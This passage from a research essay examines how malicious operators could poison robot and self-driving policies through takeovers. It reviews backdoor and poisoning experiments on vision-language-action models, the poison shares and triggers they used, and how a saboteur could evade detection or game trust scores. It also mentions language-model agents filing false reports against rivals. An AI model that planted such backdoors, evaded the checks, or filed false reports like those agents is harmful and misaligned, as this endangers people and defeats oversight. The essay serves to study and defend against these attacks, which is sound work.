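The value function also has to be independent of the people it judges. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one on 876 corrections from real users, treating behavior after a takeover as preferable to behavior before it. This may capture what users want, but bad takeovers in the training data would raise the scores of similar takeovers later. An engineer could reduce this risk by training the value function on task outcomes and leaving out data from the operator under review.

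Even an independent value function would make many mistakes, especially in rare situations, where it has few examples to learn from and a saboteur does the most damage. Rejecting every correction that scored no higher than the robot's own action would have discarded 30 to 48% of the honest corrections in the Q-OIL study. Rejecting only corrections that look disastrous would spare most of these but let subtler sabotage through. A simulator can show a collision only if it recreates the road and the other cars accurately, and it would pass the operator who stops half a meter short unless somebody had decided that half a meter is too close.

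None of the experiments described here tested such a check on deliberately bad takeovers. The *Q-OIL* team had a reference value function but used it to analyze honest corrections afterward, not to filter them before training. The case for checking therefore rests on reasoning about what value functions and simulators can detect. A direct test would mix known bad takeovers into a log of honest ones, then compare policies trained with and without the filter, including in the situations the saboteur targeted.

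## What poisoning experiments on robot imitation learning have found

The closest measurements of how much bad data one contributor needs to corrupt a policy come from experiments that poison complete demonstrations rather than takeovers. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, then test the policy with and without the trigger.

### Four backdoor experiments

Kalra et al. used behavior cloning to train a small neural network to drive in a simulated car race. *!Imperio, smolVLA* trained smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to put a Lego brick on a black square with a cheap real arm. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tested four larger vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks, and one of them on a real arm. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based policy on two commercial arms,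 a FANUC and an xArm, to sort screws by color and pack parts into boxes.

| Experiment | Real robot? | Poisoned share | Without the trigger (unpoisoned policy in brackets) | With the trigger (unpoisoned policy in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car racing | No | 2.31% of frames | Average reward 839 (841) | Accelerates in 96% of images (31%) |
| Lego brick, one bad episode | Yes | 1 of 321 episodes | About 50% success (about 50%) | 6.7% success (27.8%) |
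| Lego brick, three bad episodes | Yes | 3 of 323 episodes | About 50% success (about 50%) | 0% success (27.8%) |
| Simulated tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-OFT model | No | 5 of 500 demonstrations | 95.2% success (97.6%) | Completes the attacker's task 86.4% of the time (0%) |
| Tabletop tasks on a real arm, π0.5 model | Yes | 2 beside 200 clean demonstrations per task | 60.0% success (62.5%) | Completes the attacker's task 57.5% of the time |
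| Industrial sorting and packing | Yes | 5 demonstrations, or 10% | 37 of 40 runs succeed | Attack succeeds in 36 of 40 runs |

In the racing experiment, the trigger was a small red patch in the corner of the image. Kalra et al. added it only to images in which the driver was accelerating and left every recorded action unchanged, so each action was still right for its situation. A reviewer who judged each action by its consequences would have approved them all and recorded no errors against the person who supplied them. The policy still learned to accelerate when the patch appeared.

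The damage from this backdoor depended heavily on timing, because accelerating throws the car off the track in a sharp bend but has little effect on a straight road. When Kalra et al. showed the patch up to 100 times at random moments, the average reward fell from 833 to 795, but it fell to −4,732 when they chose moments at which the policy was almost certain that another action was right.

The Lego experiment used the least poison, with three 15-second episodes alongside 80 minutes of good data. In each poisoned episode, the instruction contained an invented word and the arm's recorded action was the same pose. After training, the arm went to that pose whenever the word appeared, even in parts of the sentence where it had never appeared in the training data.

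Poisoning can explain only part of the drop in success after a single bad episode. The strange word alone cut the unpoisoned policy's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, which leaves a further drop to 6.7%. Chance differences between training runs might account for some of that further drop, because the researchers trained only one policy at each level of poisoning. Even after poisoning, the arm kept making roughly the right movements instead of adopting the pose.

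The industrial experiment comes closest to a takeover, because Zhang, Zeng and colleagues altered only one segment of each poisoned demonstration, so that the robot dropped an item while lifting it. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object near the edge of the scene. The researchers conclude that the poisoning did not harm normal performance, but they give no results for an unpoisoned policy to compare against.

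The researchers also tested a defense that works while the robot is running. Before the policy acts, the software removes regions of the image that attract the policy's attention but lie outside the work area. The robot completed all five sorting runs with the trigger in view, although the results also list one run in which the attack took effect. On a small onboard computer, the defense reduced the number of cycles the robot completed in ten minutes from 32 to 29. It is designed for triggers in the background, so it could miss one on an item that the robot handles. It would also not stop a bad correction that needs no trigger.

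### Breaking a task and redirecting it

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports high success rates for an attacker who has more power than an operator. The attacker can inspect the model's parameters, design the trigger object to suit them, and control how the model trains on the poisoned demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers also tested two earlier attacks that use a fixed trigger and ordinary training on the mixed data. The figures below are averages over four models and four sets of simulated tasks, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned.

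| Attack | Fails the instructed task when the trigger appears | Completes the attacker's task when the trigger appears | Loss of normal success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 13% | 0% | None |
| Plain object as trigger, ordinary training | 80% | 13% | 8.7 |
| Plain object and a written phrase, ordinary training | 78% | 16% | 9.6 |
| Specially designed object, specialized training | 93% | 78% | 3.8 |

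An operator who controls only the data resembles the attackers who poisoned the demonstrations but left the training process unchanged. In those attacks, poisoning 1% of the demonstrations was usually enough to make the robot fail when the trigger appeared, but rarely enough to make it complete the attacker's task. The robot almost always reached for the trigger object, then failed at a later stage, such as releasing it or setting it down on the plate. A robot arm has to grasp, lift, carry and release an object correctly to complete the attacker's task, but a car can do serious harm by accelerating for one second. The failure rates are therefore probably the better guide to what a malicious driver could achieve.

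The design of the trigger mattered more than the specialized training. On one set of tasks, a plain object with specialized training redirected the robot 20.4% of the time. A designed object did so 68.8% of the time with simpler, mixed training and 86.4% of the time with specialized training. A saboteur who had obtained the model could therefore succeed much more often than the ordinary attacks did, even without controlling the training.

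On the real arm, the poisoned policy failed the instructed task in 72 of 80 trials with the trigger present. It also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 72 failures. In 46 trials, the robot picked up the trigger object and put it on the plate, against its instructions, which is better evidence that the attack worked.

### Bad demonstrations without a trigger

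An operator can also teach a bad habit that needs no trigger. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations of a real arm moving a cup. In 30 of the 130 demonstrations (23%), the arm released the cup in the wrong place and toppled it. A policy trained on all 130 picked up this habit, while one trained on the other 100 succeeded in all 20 trials. All the real-robot tests used the same 30 bad demonstrations, so they don't show whether fewer would have been enough.

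The result is surprising because the policy, ACT, minimizes absolute error. In the braking example, this protected the policy as long as bad corrections were in the minority, but here a minority of 23% was enough to teach the wrong behavior. The arm's position may have already differed slightly between good and bad demonstrations before the release. The network could then treat them as separate situations, and the bad demonstrations would be the majority in theirs. If so, the arithmetic for rare situations underestimates the effect of a consistent minority.

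Further training on good data did not reliably undo the effects of bad demonstrations. A short round of extra training on the 100 good demonstrations moved ACT's actions only 1.6% of the way toward those of the policy trained without the bad ones. The larger π0.5 model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials after similar training, although its measured actions had moved only 4.6% of the way. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 5,000 steps of training on clean data reduced the attacker's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4% and the normal success rate from 95.2% to 90.2%. On the industrial arm, the attack still worked in three or four of five runs after extra training on clean data, and the robot completed the task in none of them.

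A likely reason backdoors survive is that clean recordings don't contradict them. If the trigger never appears in the new data, the policy can learn everything in that data and still respond to the trigger. An honest correction made when the policy misbehaves does contradict the bad behavior, so it could remove the backdoor more effectively than the same amount of general clean data.

Retraining from scratch without the 30 bad demonstrations was the most reliable remedy for the toppled cups, but Li and colleagues already knew which demonstrations were bad.

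### Malicious demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers at the University of Waterloo studied a demonstrator who tries to do harm while appearing normal. They attacked inverse reinforcement learning, a form of imitation learning that infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy to earn that reward. A widely used version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, summarizes each demonstration by its feature counts, which measure how much of each relevant feature it contains, such as the number of steps spent beside a cliff. The method fits a reward so that the resulting behavior matches the demonstrators' average feature counts but is otherwise as random as possible.

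An earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), had already constructed demonstrations that manipulate this method, on the assumption that people might misrepresent their preferences to get a robot to serve them. The Waterloo demonstrator wants the policy to do badly. Alipanah and Pant (2025), in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, define the demonstrator's problem as

minimize the true return, subject to ‖μ_malicious − μ_expert‖ ≤ ε

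The return is the total reward, μ is the list of expected feature counts, and ε is how far the malicious demonstrator's counts may differ from the expert's. When ε is small, the malicious demonstrator closely resembles an expert by these counts.

Alipanah and Pant tested the attack in Cliff World, a small simulated grid, with 1,000 demonstrations. When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the learned policy's average return fell by about 10 units. The drop grew almost in proportion to both the malicious share and ε. When the malicious demonstrator mimicked the expert closely, the drop stayed limited even at high malicious shares.

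Simple algebra helps to explain this pattern. If a fraction δ of the demonstrations is malicious, the average feature counts become

(1 − δ) · μ_expert + δ · μ_malicious

which differs from the expert's counts by at most δ · ε. The true reward in this experiment is a weighted sum of the features. If the learned policy reproduced the average counts exactly, its return could therefore fall by at most δ · ε times the length of the list of reward weights. With invented values of 0.1 for δ, 0.5 for ε and 100 for the length, the largest possible loss is 5. A policy trained to maximize the inferred reward need not reproduce the counts exactly, however, so this is not a guarantee.

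A University of Waterloo thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, extended the tests to a second grid with four rooms. It found that malicious demonstrations making up 10% of the data did substantially more harm than the same amount of random noise, which supports distinguishing sabotage from honest error.

The experiments involved no robots or human demonstrators, and most methods that learn from takeovers copy actions instead of inferring a reward. When a method copies actions, looking normal is probably a weaker sign that poisoned data will do little damage. The twelve bad corrections in the braking example would barely change the operator's average speed or braking, but a policy that copies them could still learn to accelerate toward a stopped car.

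### From demonstrations to takeovers

Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that poisons live human corrections over repeated rounds of training, though one may exist elsewhere, for example among a company's internal tests. Until someone publishes such a study, any estimate of how many malicious takeovers are enough to poison a model has to be inferred from related experiments.

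*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies a developer who periodically updates a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, with logs from deployed robots, much as in a takeover pipeline. An insider alters some of those logs, so the model makes wrong predictions and the robot plans badly. The insider changes the recorded outcome of an action, whereas a malicious operator would supply the action itself. The attack was tested only in simulation. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) models a malicious supplier of teleoperation data whose recordings look safe but cause a world model to generate dangerous training examples.

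Work on federated learning covers attacks over several rounds. In each round, many cars train their own copies of a shared model and send back the changes to its parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a model that predicts vehicle paths, and common defenses failed to stop it. *FedWM-Guard* (2026) considers compromised vehicles that coordinate across rounds. These attackers can design the parameter changes directly, which gives them much finer control than a driver has through a steering wheel.

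Takeovers are harder to exploit than demonstrations for several reasons. Most of the attackers described here edited recordings or supplied complete ones, but an operator who takes over has to perform every bad action on a working machine, perhaps in front of colleagues or passengers, and has to start from wherever the policy has taken it. Some pipelines also discard unsuccessful runs, which would have removed the Lego episodes in which the arm went to one pose and stayed there.

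Triggers are another obstacle, because an operator usually can't insert a word into the robot's instructions or a patch into its camera image. They might be able to use a physical trigger, which in *State Backdoor* (2026) is just the arm's starting pose, but somebody would have to recreate it later to set off the behavior. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which also uses a starting pose, assumes by default that the attacker has altered 20% of the demonstrations, far more than one operator in a large fleet would supply.

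Dataset size may matter most, but nobody knows how it affects poisoning. Most of the robot-arm experiments poisoned small training sets of about 50 to 500 demonstrations. For a fleet that trains on 1,000 hours of recordings, matching the three bad Lego episodes would take about nine hours of sabotage if the attack depends on the share of bad data, but perhaps only 45 seconds if it depends on the number of bad examples. *!Imperio, smolVLA* cites research in which 250 poisoned samples worked on language models of very different sizes, but leaves open whether anything similar holds for larger robot datasets.

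Other differences favor a malicious operator. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out that an industrial robot may reject or cut short a malicious movement that exceeds its physical limits. A takeover avoids this problem because the robot has already carried out the movement. Takeovers can also carry extra weight in training and count against what the policy did beforehand, whereas a bad demonstration only adds an example to copy.

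The attackers in the demonstration experiments had to overcome many good recordings of the same task, but a malicious operator can target a rare situation for which there are only a few honest corrections. Later rounds may add few more honest corrections, because the robot may need less human control after fine-tuning. In *ARMADA* (2025), the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning.

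Repeated rounds of training could help both saboteurs and honest operators. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), the robot receives updated policies between attempts within a single session. A saboteur operating such a system could see whether earlier takeovers had changed the robot's behavior, then repeat them or try something else. The attackers in the demonstration experiments poisoned the data once and had no such feedback. Honest operators could also see the new behavior and start correcting it in the same session if they happened to encounter the situation the saboteur had chosen.

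## Whether sabotage would stand out from ordinary takeovers

Honest operators who undo a saboteur's work may never realize it was sabotage, because they see a policy that behaves badly, and correcting that is their job. The engineers who receive the recordings are more likely to notice, but they have to pick out the deliberately bad takeovers from a much larger number of honest ones, many of them clumsy, late or unnecessary.

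Crude sabotage would be easy to find. If somebody takes over and drives into a parked car, an engineer will find the recording because of the crash. It's much harder to notice a takeover that only wastes time, or one that teaches the policy a habit that becomes dangerous later, in different traffic.

### How bad honest corrections are

The most detailed measurements come from the *Q-OIL* study of eight practiced operators, which covered 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The conditions favored good corrections, because the arm always started in the same position and the researchers removed rotation from the controls to make them easier to use.

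Even so, as mentioned earlier, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The researchers also measured how much worse the human's action was than the best one available. The robot received a reward only for finishing the task, and each step of delay reduced the value of that reward by a fixed percentage, so they could convert the value of an action into the number of steps still needed after it. They then calculated

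suboptimality = steps to the goal after the person's action / steps to the goal after the best action

If each step of delay lowers an action's value by 1%, an action worth 0.82 is about 20 steps from success and an action worth 0.55 is about 60 steps away. Choosing the second when the first was available gives a suboptimality of 3. Suboptimality averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for complete human demonstrations. One likely reason is that a takeover begins wherever the robot has got into trouble, while a demonstration begins from a convenient position.

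A single poor action matters little if the takeover as a whole helps, so the team also scored entire takeovers:

progress = (steps to the goal at the start − steps to the goal at the end) / length of the takeover

A 10-step takeover that reduces the remaining distance from 50 steps to 44 scores 0.6. If the robot ends up 53 steps away, the score is −0.3. A score of 1 is roughly an expert's pace. In the study, 83.0% of the honest takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero. The takeovers that scored below zero left the robot further from success than when the person stepped in, which is the result a saboteur would want.

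The scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. They come from a learned value function, and people often did the task differently from the fully trained robot, such as by grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A sensible grasp could therefore score badly. But engineers looking for sabotage would probably have to use a similar score, so they would get the same false alarms.

The timing of honest takeovers is no easier to predict. Participants tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and the quality of its action at that moment made little difference. (They were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the study's own procedure may have encouraged this.) The researchers built a model of this habit and tested it on takeovers that they had not used to build it:

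| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people really took over | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Even the best rule missed 39% of the takeovers, so an engineer who treated every unexpectedly timed takeover as suspicious would suspect every participant.

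False alarms are a serious problem when sabotage is rare. Suppose a company records 100,000 takeovers, of which 100 are malicious, and reviewers examine every takeover that set the task back. If all the malicious takeovers did so, along with 30.1% of the honest ones, the reviewers would have about 30,200 recordings to examine, and only about one in 300 would be malicious. A stricter test might flag 80% of the malicious takeovers and 1% of the honest ones, leaving about 1,080 recordings, of which 7% would be malicious. A small team could review that many, but the test would miss 20 malicious takeovers.

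Adding up each operator's results makes persistent sabotage much easier to see. With an honest setback rate of 30.1%, an operator who made 50 takeovers would cause about 15 setbacks, so 50 setbacks would be unmistakable. But the saboteur in the braking example needed only twelve bad takeovers. If that person also made 188 honest ones, they would cause about 69 setbacks, compared with about 60 for a typical honest operator who made 200 takeovers. About one honest operator in ten would do at least that badly by chance.

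### Why drivers take over from Autopilot and FSD

Car drivers have many more reasons to take over than a robot's operator does. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analyzed interviews with 103 Tesla owners. All used Autopilot, the company's standard driver assistance, and 82% also used an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which extends the assistance from highways to other roads.

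Some of the drivers' reasons for taking over fit the expert-label assumption well, such as the car steering toward adjacent traffic, running red lights or jerking the wheel back and forth. Other reasons had little to do with the car's competence, and the resulting recordings could easily look like sabotage. The first column below comes from the interviews, and the other two are inferences from them.

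| Honest reason | What the recording might show | Sabotage that it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is in a hurry | The driver speeds up although the car was driving legally | Teaching the policy to speed |
| The driver wants some fun at a traffic light | Hard acceleration when the light changes | Teaching abrupt starts |
| The driver tests each software release on the same stretch of road | Repeated takeovers in one place | Concentrating bad corrections on one situation |
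| The driver is embarrassed, or a passenger is nervous | A takeover while the car is in no danger | Marking good driving as bad |
| The driver accidentally turns the wheel too hard | A brief, pointless swerve | Teaching erratic steering |

A takeover can also look reckless when the driver meant it as a precaution. One owner described turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic. He was unsure whether the car would accelerate quickly enough, so he sometimes pressed the accelerator himself. A reviewer would see a person take control and speed up in front of oncoming cars. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some takeovers of this kind may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows what the car would have done. This uncertainty also makes it hard to prove that a takeover was malicious.

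The interviews show why drivers disengage the system but not how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited owners through online forums and social media, and 91% of those interviewed were men, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. Their definition of disengaging also includes leaving the system off for a whole trip, or for weeks after a bad software release, and neither produces a correction.

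Nordhoff and De Winter list drivers' reasons for taking over, and none is an attempt to mislead Tesla's training software. This is weak evidence that it never happens, since a saboteur would be unlikely to admit it. Some drivers do trick their cars for convenience. Nordhoff and De Winter cite earlier research in which Autopilot users manipulated the steering wheel so that the system would register them as paying attention.

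A fleet's recordings will contain some bad driving even if nobody is trying to poison them. Ashok Elluswamy, head of Tesla's AI team, said in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that some human drivers do horrible things "for no good reason, maybe for fun".

An engineer could reduce the confusion by comparing each takeover with others in similar conditions, since braking hard is more reasonable on ice than on a dry road. That is difficult for a whole fleet. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety studies supporting the company's case for approval in Europe, says that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Video of a single takeover would show much of this, but a person or other software would have to examine it.

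### Tesla's takeover menu

The obvious way to learn whether a driver took over because of a dangerous mistake or on a whim is to ask the driver. Tesla has let drivers send voice comments after a takeover since 2023, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. An on-screen prompt also asked why they had taken over, but it disappeared after a few seconds if ignored.

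Tesla made the question compulsory in late April 2026, with FSD version 14.3.2. The prompt stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note, and Electrek found that it remained even when the car was parked. Tesla then revised the menu twice within days. The second revision made it smaller and stopped it from blocking other controls, such as navigation and climate.

News reports disagree about the names of the options:

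| Version of the menu | Options | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First version, late April 2026 | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other | Electrek |
| First revision, a few days later | "Navigation" replaces "Other" | Electrek |
| Second revision, about May 1, 2026 | Navigation, Preference, Discomfort, Critical | Tesla North |
| Menu as described in November 2026 | Parking, Navigation, Critical, Other | Teslarati |

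Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives the same options as Electrek for the first two versions. The November list could reflect a later revision or a writer's faulty memory. If Tesla did change the options, it would have to interpret each answer by software version, because a driver complaining about the route might have chosen "Other" one week and "Navigation" the next.

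Many answers were unreliable. A Teslarati writer sometimes took over to back into his parking space, which FSD did not let him choose to do. He usually pressed "Preference", which he called a false positive because he had no complaint about the car's driving. Other owners told Electrek that they pressed an option at random to clear the screen. Drivers could also double-tap a button on the steering wheel, which sent Tesla an empty voice note. After the second revision, they could leave the question on the screen and answer it later, when they might remember the event less well.

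In November 2026, Tesla began sending FSD version 15, which no longer had the menu, to a first group of customers. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes the change and says that many annoyed owners had been answering "Critical" every time. Its writer did not know whether Tesla removed the menu because of the complaints or because it no longer needed the answers.

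Even a modest number of such owners could make the "Critical" label almost useless. The reports rest on what owners told journalists, and nobody has published a count, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of takeovers are truly critical, and one driver in five presses "Critical" every time while the rest answer accurately. If all drivers take over equally often, 24% of takeovers will carry the label, and only about a fifth of those will be critical. A saboteur who takes over from a car that is driving well and presses "Critical" would be doing nothing unusual.

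The menu could have helped against honest confusion if drivers had answered carefully, but it was unlikely to catch a liar. It had no option for "I made a mistake" or for sabotage. The voice notes might contain more information, since a lying driver has to make up a story that fits the video. However, Tesla North describes the notes as anonymous, and if that is right, Tesla could not use them to track each driver's honesty.

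The unreliable answers could also have distorted Tesla's main claim for version 15. The release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), say a new vision system improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), from the motoring site paultan.org, points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new rate with. If the older figure came from drivers' answers, people who pressed "Critical" for everything would have inflated it. Tesla may well have used another measure, such as its engineers' review of the recordings.

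Another feature may distort the signal from drivers who don't take over. According to the release notes for version 14.3.3, as copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), the car now displays the distance driven without an intervention and the driver's longest streak. A driver close to a personal record has a small reason to tolerate a mistake by the car. If Tesla treated the absence of a takeover as approval, as Expert Intervention Learning does, it would train on these tolerated mistakes as if the driver had approved of them.

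### What Tesla has said about training on takeovers

In the release notes for FSD version 14.3.3, Tesla asks drivers to help improve the software by choosing a reason after taking over, but doesn't explain what it does with the answers. It also says that it used reinforcement learning on hard examples from its fleet, but not whether those examples included takeovers. Press reports often go further and assume that takeovers feed directly into FSD's training. Electrek, for example, infers that compulsory answers give Tesla a "cleaner training signal".

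In *Article 39*, Tesla says FSD's neural network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The phrase suggests that the company selects good driving before training on it, but doesn't show how Tesla recognizes good driving or whether that includes what drivers do during takeovers.

Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said that Tesla's fleet records far more driving than the company can store, so it keeps a small part. Explicit triggers select some recordings, and small neural networks that detect particular kinds of scene select others. Tesla also compares its model's predictions with what happened. A takeover would often produce a mismatch, because the person does something the model would not have done. This selection could therefore favor a saboteur's unusual action, whereas the loss filter in the robot fleet that Yu and colleagues described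 would tend to discard it. But Elluswamy was describing how Tesla finds interesting recordings, and he did not say that the model then copies the person's action in each one.

Elluswamy did describe a different use for takeovers in his 2026 talk. He showed a case in which the car had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the recording in a learned simulator with newer software in control, and the car gave the pedestrian more room. The takeover served as a test case, and the network didn't have to copy anything the driver did.

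A third use is training the simulator, which predicts what the cameras will see after a given action. Elluswamy said in 2025 that any kind of driving, optimal or not, is good enough for this purpose.

How much harm a malicious takeover could do depends on which of these uses Tesla makes of it:

- If the policy copies the driver's action, the takeover can teach the policy to repeat it.
- If the takeover becomes a test case, it can waste engineers' time or lead them to "fix" good behavior, but they have a chance to notice that the car had done nothing wrong.
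- If the recording trains only the simulator, a bad action does little harm, because the recording still shows truthfully what happened next.

The second and third uses protect Tesla better than copying every correction would. The protection would be incomplete if Tesla also trained the policy on the same recordings, and none of these statements rules that out.

Some features of version 15 do learn from what drivers choose. FSD slows down for speed cameras, but if a driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing there. A driver who misuses this feature affects only that car. The navigation system, by contrast, learns from route preferences across the fleet, so a group of people who all avoided the same street might be able to influence other drivers' routes. Tesla has not published any test of this.

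### Who could act in bad faith

Drivers are the largest group, and each driver has the least influence. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. If every vehicle contributed equally to a collection of takeovers, each would supply less than 0.0001% of it. Each person in a team of 20 teleoperators who contributed equally would supply 5%, about 65,000 times as much.

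These averages understate a driver's influence in rarely visited places, such as an unusual junction on a remote road, where a local driver could repeat a bad takeover every day. Car owners also have no colleague watching them and no supervisor reviewing their driving. But they can't know whether the company will keep a particular recording, and doing anything dangerous usually means risking their own car and perhaps their own life.

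A malicious safety operator or teleoperator would have some advantages, because the company has usually chosen their recordings for training from the start and they may understand what the engineers do with the data. But their employer can review their work, and because there are few of them, each supplies a large share of the data and soon has a long record.

That record is less useful when there is no other operator to compare it with. In the *Q-OIL* experiments on a real single-armed robot, one person supervised the training on all three tasks. If that person always grasped an object in a slow or awkward way, the engineers would have no other operator's recordings to compare, so they could not use them to see that it was unusual.

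Operators at an outsourced supplier may all make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions and receive the same training. Agreement between ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between ten people who learned separately. A malicious manager could give all ten a bad instruction without any of them knowing its purpose. The operators would be acting honestly, and nothing in their individual records would look suspicious.

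Suppliers might also act in bad faith without wanting to harm the policy. If a contract pays for each correction, the supplier earns more when its staff take over unnecessarily. If it pays only for successful attempts, staff have a reason to take over early and do the easy part themselves. Both habits would misrepresent where the robot needs help. They would presumably be more common than sabotage, since they bring in money.

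Some remote workers help cars without taking over the driving. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but they can request help from a remote assistant in confusing situations. In February 2026, Waymo told US senators that some of its assistants work in the Philippines, and that it screens assistants before they start. It said about 70 are on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, so each has considerable influence over how the fleet handles these situations.

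But Waymo's assistants give guidance and do not drive. An assistant might tell the car that a lane is closed, and the car's software decides how to use the answer while continuing to steer and brake. A policy therefore has no human steering to copy. The answers could still serve as training labels, for instance to teach the software to recognize closed lanes, and a dishonest assistant could then supply false ones. Those figures don't establish that Waymo trains on the answers, so its remote assistance is evidence of who holds such jobs and where, but not an example of the risk.

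### Insider precedents

There is no known public case of a driver, safety operator or teleoperator deliberately poisoning a policy through takeovers. The nearest well-known precedent comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and involved a different kind of access. In October 2024, the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model in a research project. It said that its commercial products were unaffected and that online reports had greatly exaggerated the damage, but it later sued the former intern.

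The case shows that screening and supervision don't always prevent sabotage, even at a large technology company. We can't infer much from it about how easily a teleoperator could do the same. According to ByteDance, the intern interfered directly with the training work, whereas a teleoperator can only contribute recordings, which have an effect only if the engineers use them.

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but confirmed the dismissal only in October, after rumors had spread on Chinese social media. A company that catches a dishonest operator has little reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. Engineers look for a cause when training software crashes for no apparent reason, but a teleoperator who sets a task back in a third of their takeovers would look much like the honest participants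 in the *Q-OIL* study.

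## Whether trust weights hold against an operator who adapts to them

An operator who knows that the company keeps a record can behave well in most takeovers and badly only where it does the most harm. Trust weights protect a policy from this operator only if the company can still identify them from the record. The experiments on weighting demonstrators in robot learning used people and programs that were unskilled, random or consistently bad, and none of these demonstrators tried to protect a trust score. The closest measurements come from crowdsourcing, content moderation and simulated groups of software agents.

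### What a good record hides

Suppose that reviewers mark takeovers as good or bad, and that the company calculates

trust score = (good takeovers + 1) / (all takeovers + 2)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator gives a newcomer with no record a score of 0.5. After 200 good takeovers, an operator has a score of 201 / 202 = 0.995. Two bad takeovers lower it to 0.985, and ten lower it to 0.948. An honest operator who made ten mistakes in 210 takeovers would have the same score as a saboteur who deliberately caused harm in ten of 210.

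If the dishonest operator in the rare braking situation had 200 good takeovers on record, and reviewers marked all twelve bad ones, the operator's score would be 0.939. With the scores used as trust weights, a policy that learns the average would brake at 0.66 m/s² instead of 0.6, when the right answer is 3. A trust weight of 0.1 would have solved the problem, but this operator's score would fall that low only after about 1,800 bad takeovers.

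Reviewers who recognized the twelve bad takeovers would delete them. Trust weights matter for the takeovers that nobody has checked. The company can judge those only by the operator's other behavior, which a careful saboteur keeps free of anything suspicious.

Trust weights can do more harm than equal weights. Suppose the eight honest corrections came from newcomers with a score of 0.5, while the twelve bad ones, not yet marked, came from a trusted veteran. Each of the veteran's corrections then counts about twice as much as a newcomer's. The weighted average is almost zero, so the car would roll toward the obstacle without braking. Long-serving operators usually deserve their extra weight, but they also know best what the engineers check.

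In research on reputation systems, a sleeper is a participant who builds up trust and then abuses it. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated sleepers in a supply chain for computer chips. They behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then turned bad. Their reputation eventually fell to the level of participants who had been bad from the start, and a steeper penalty shortened the delay. The paper concludes that sleepers gain no long-term advantage. That is reassuring for a market, where a cheat has to keep cheating to profit, but the twelve bad takeovers in the braking example last only one minute in total, so an operator could finish them before losing much trust.

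The choice of formula also affects how quickly a system recovers. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013) compared four reputation formulas in simulations where some workers turned malicious partway through. Recovery was slow with a formula that only lowered reputations, because the malicious workers' scores first had to fall below those of every worker who had stayed reliable. The system recovered fastest with a formula that also raised reliable workers' scores, but it had to audit far more work just after the others turned malicious.

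### Losing trust faster

The obvious fix is to make trust easier to lose than to gain. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this with language-model agents that competed at marketing, running chatbots or fishing. The agents could report rivals for breaking the rules. Half the agents in each group were bad, and many of these filed false reports. A trust score much like the one above determined how much an agent's reports counted, but an agent could file two false reports for every true one and keep a score of about one third indefinitely.

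Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report cost more than the last. Applied to takeovers, their formula becomes

trust score = (good + 1) / (good + 2 + k × (1 + 2 + … + bad))

where good and bad are the numbers of takeovers of each kind. With k = 3, the first bad takeover counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine.

| Operator | Good takeovers | Bad takeovers | Simple score | Escalating score, k = 3 |
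|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 2 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
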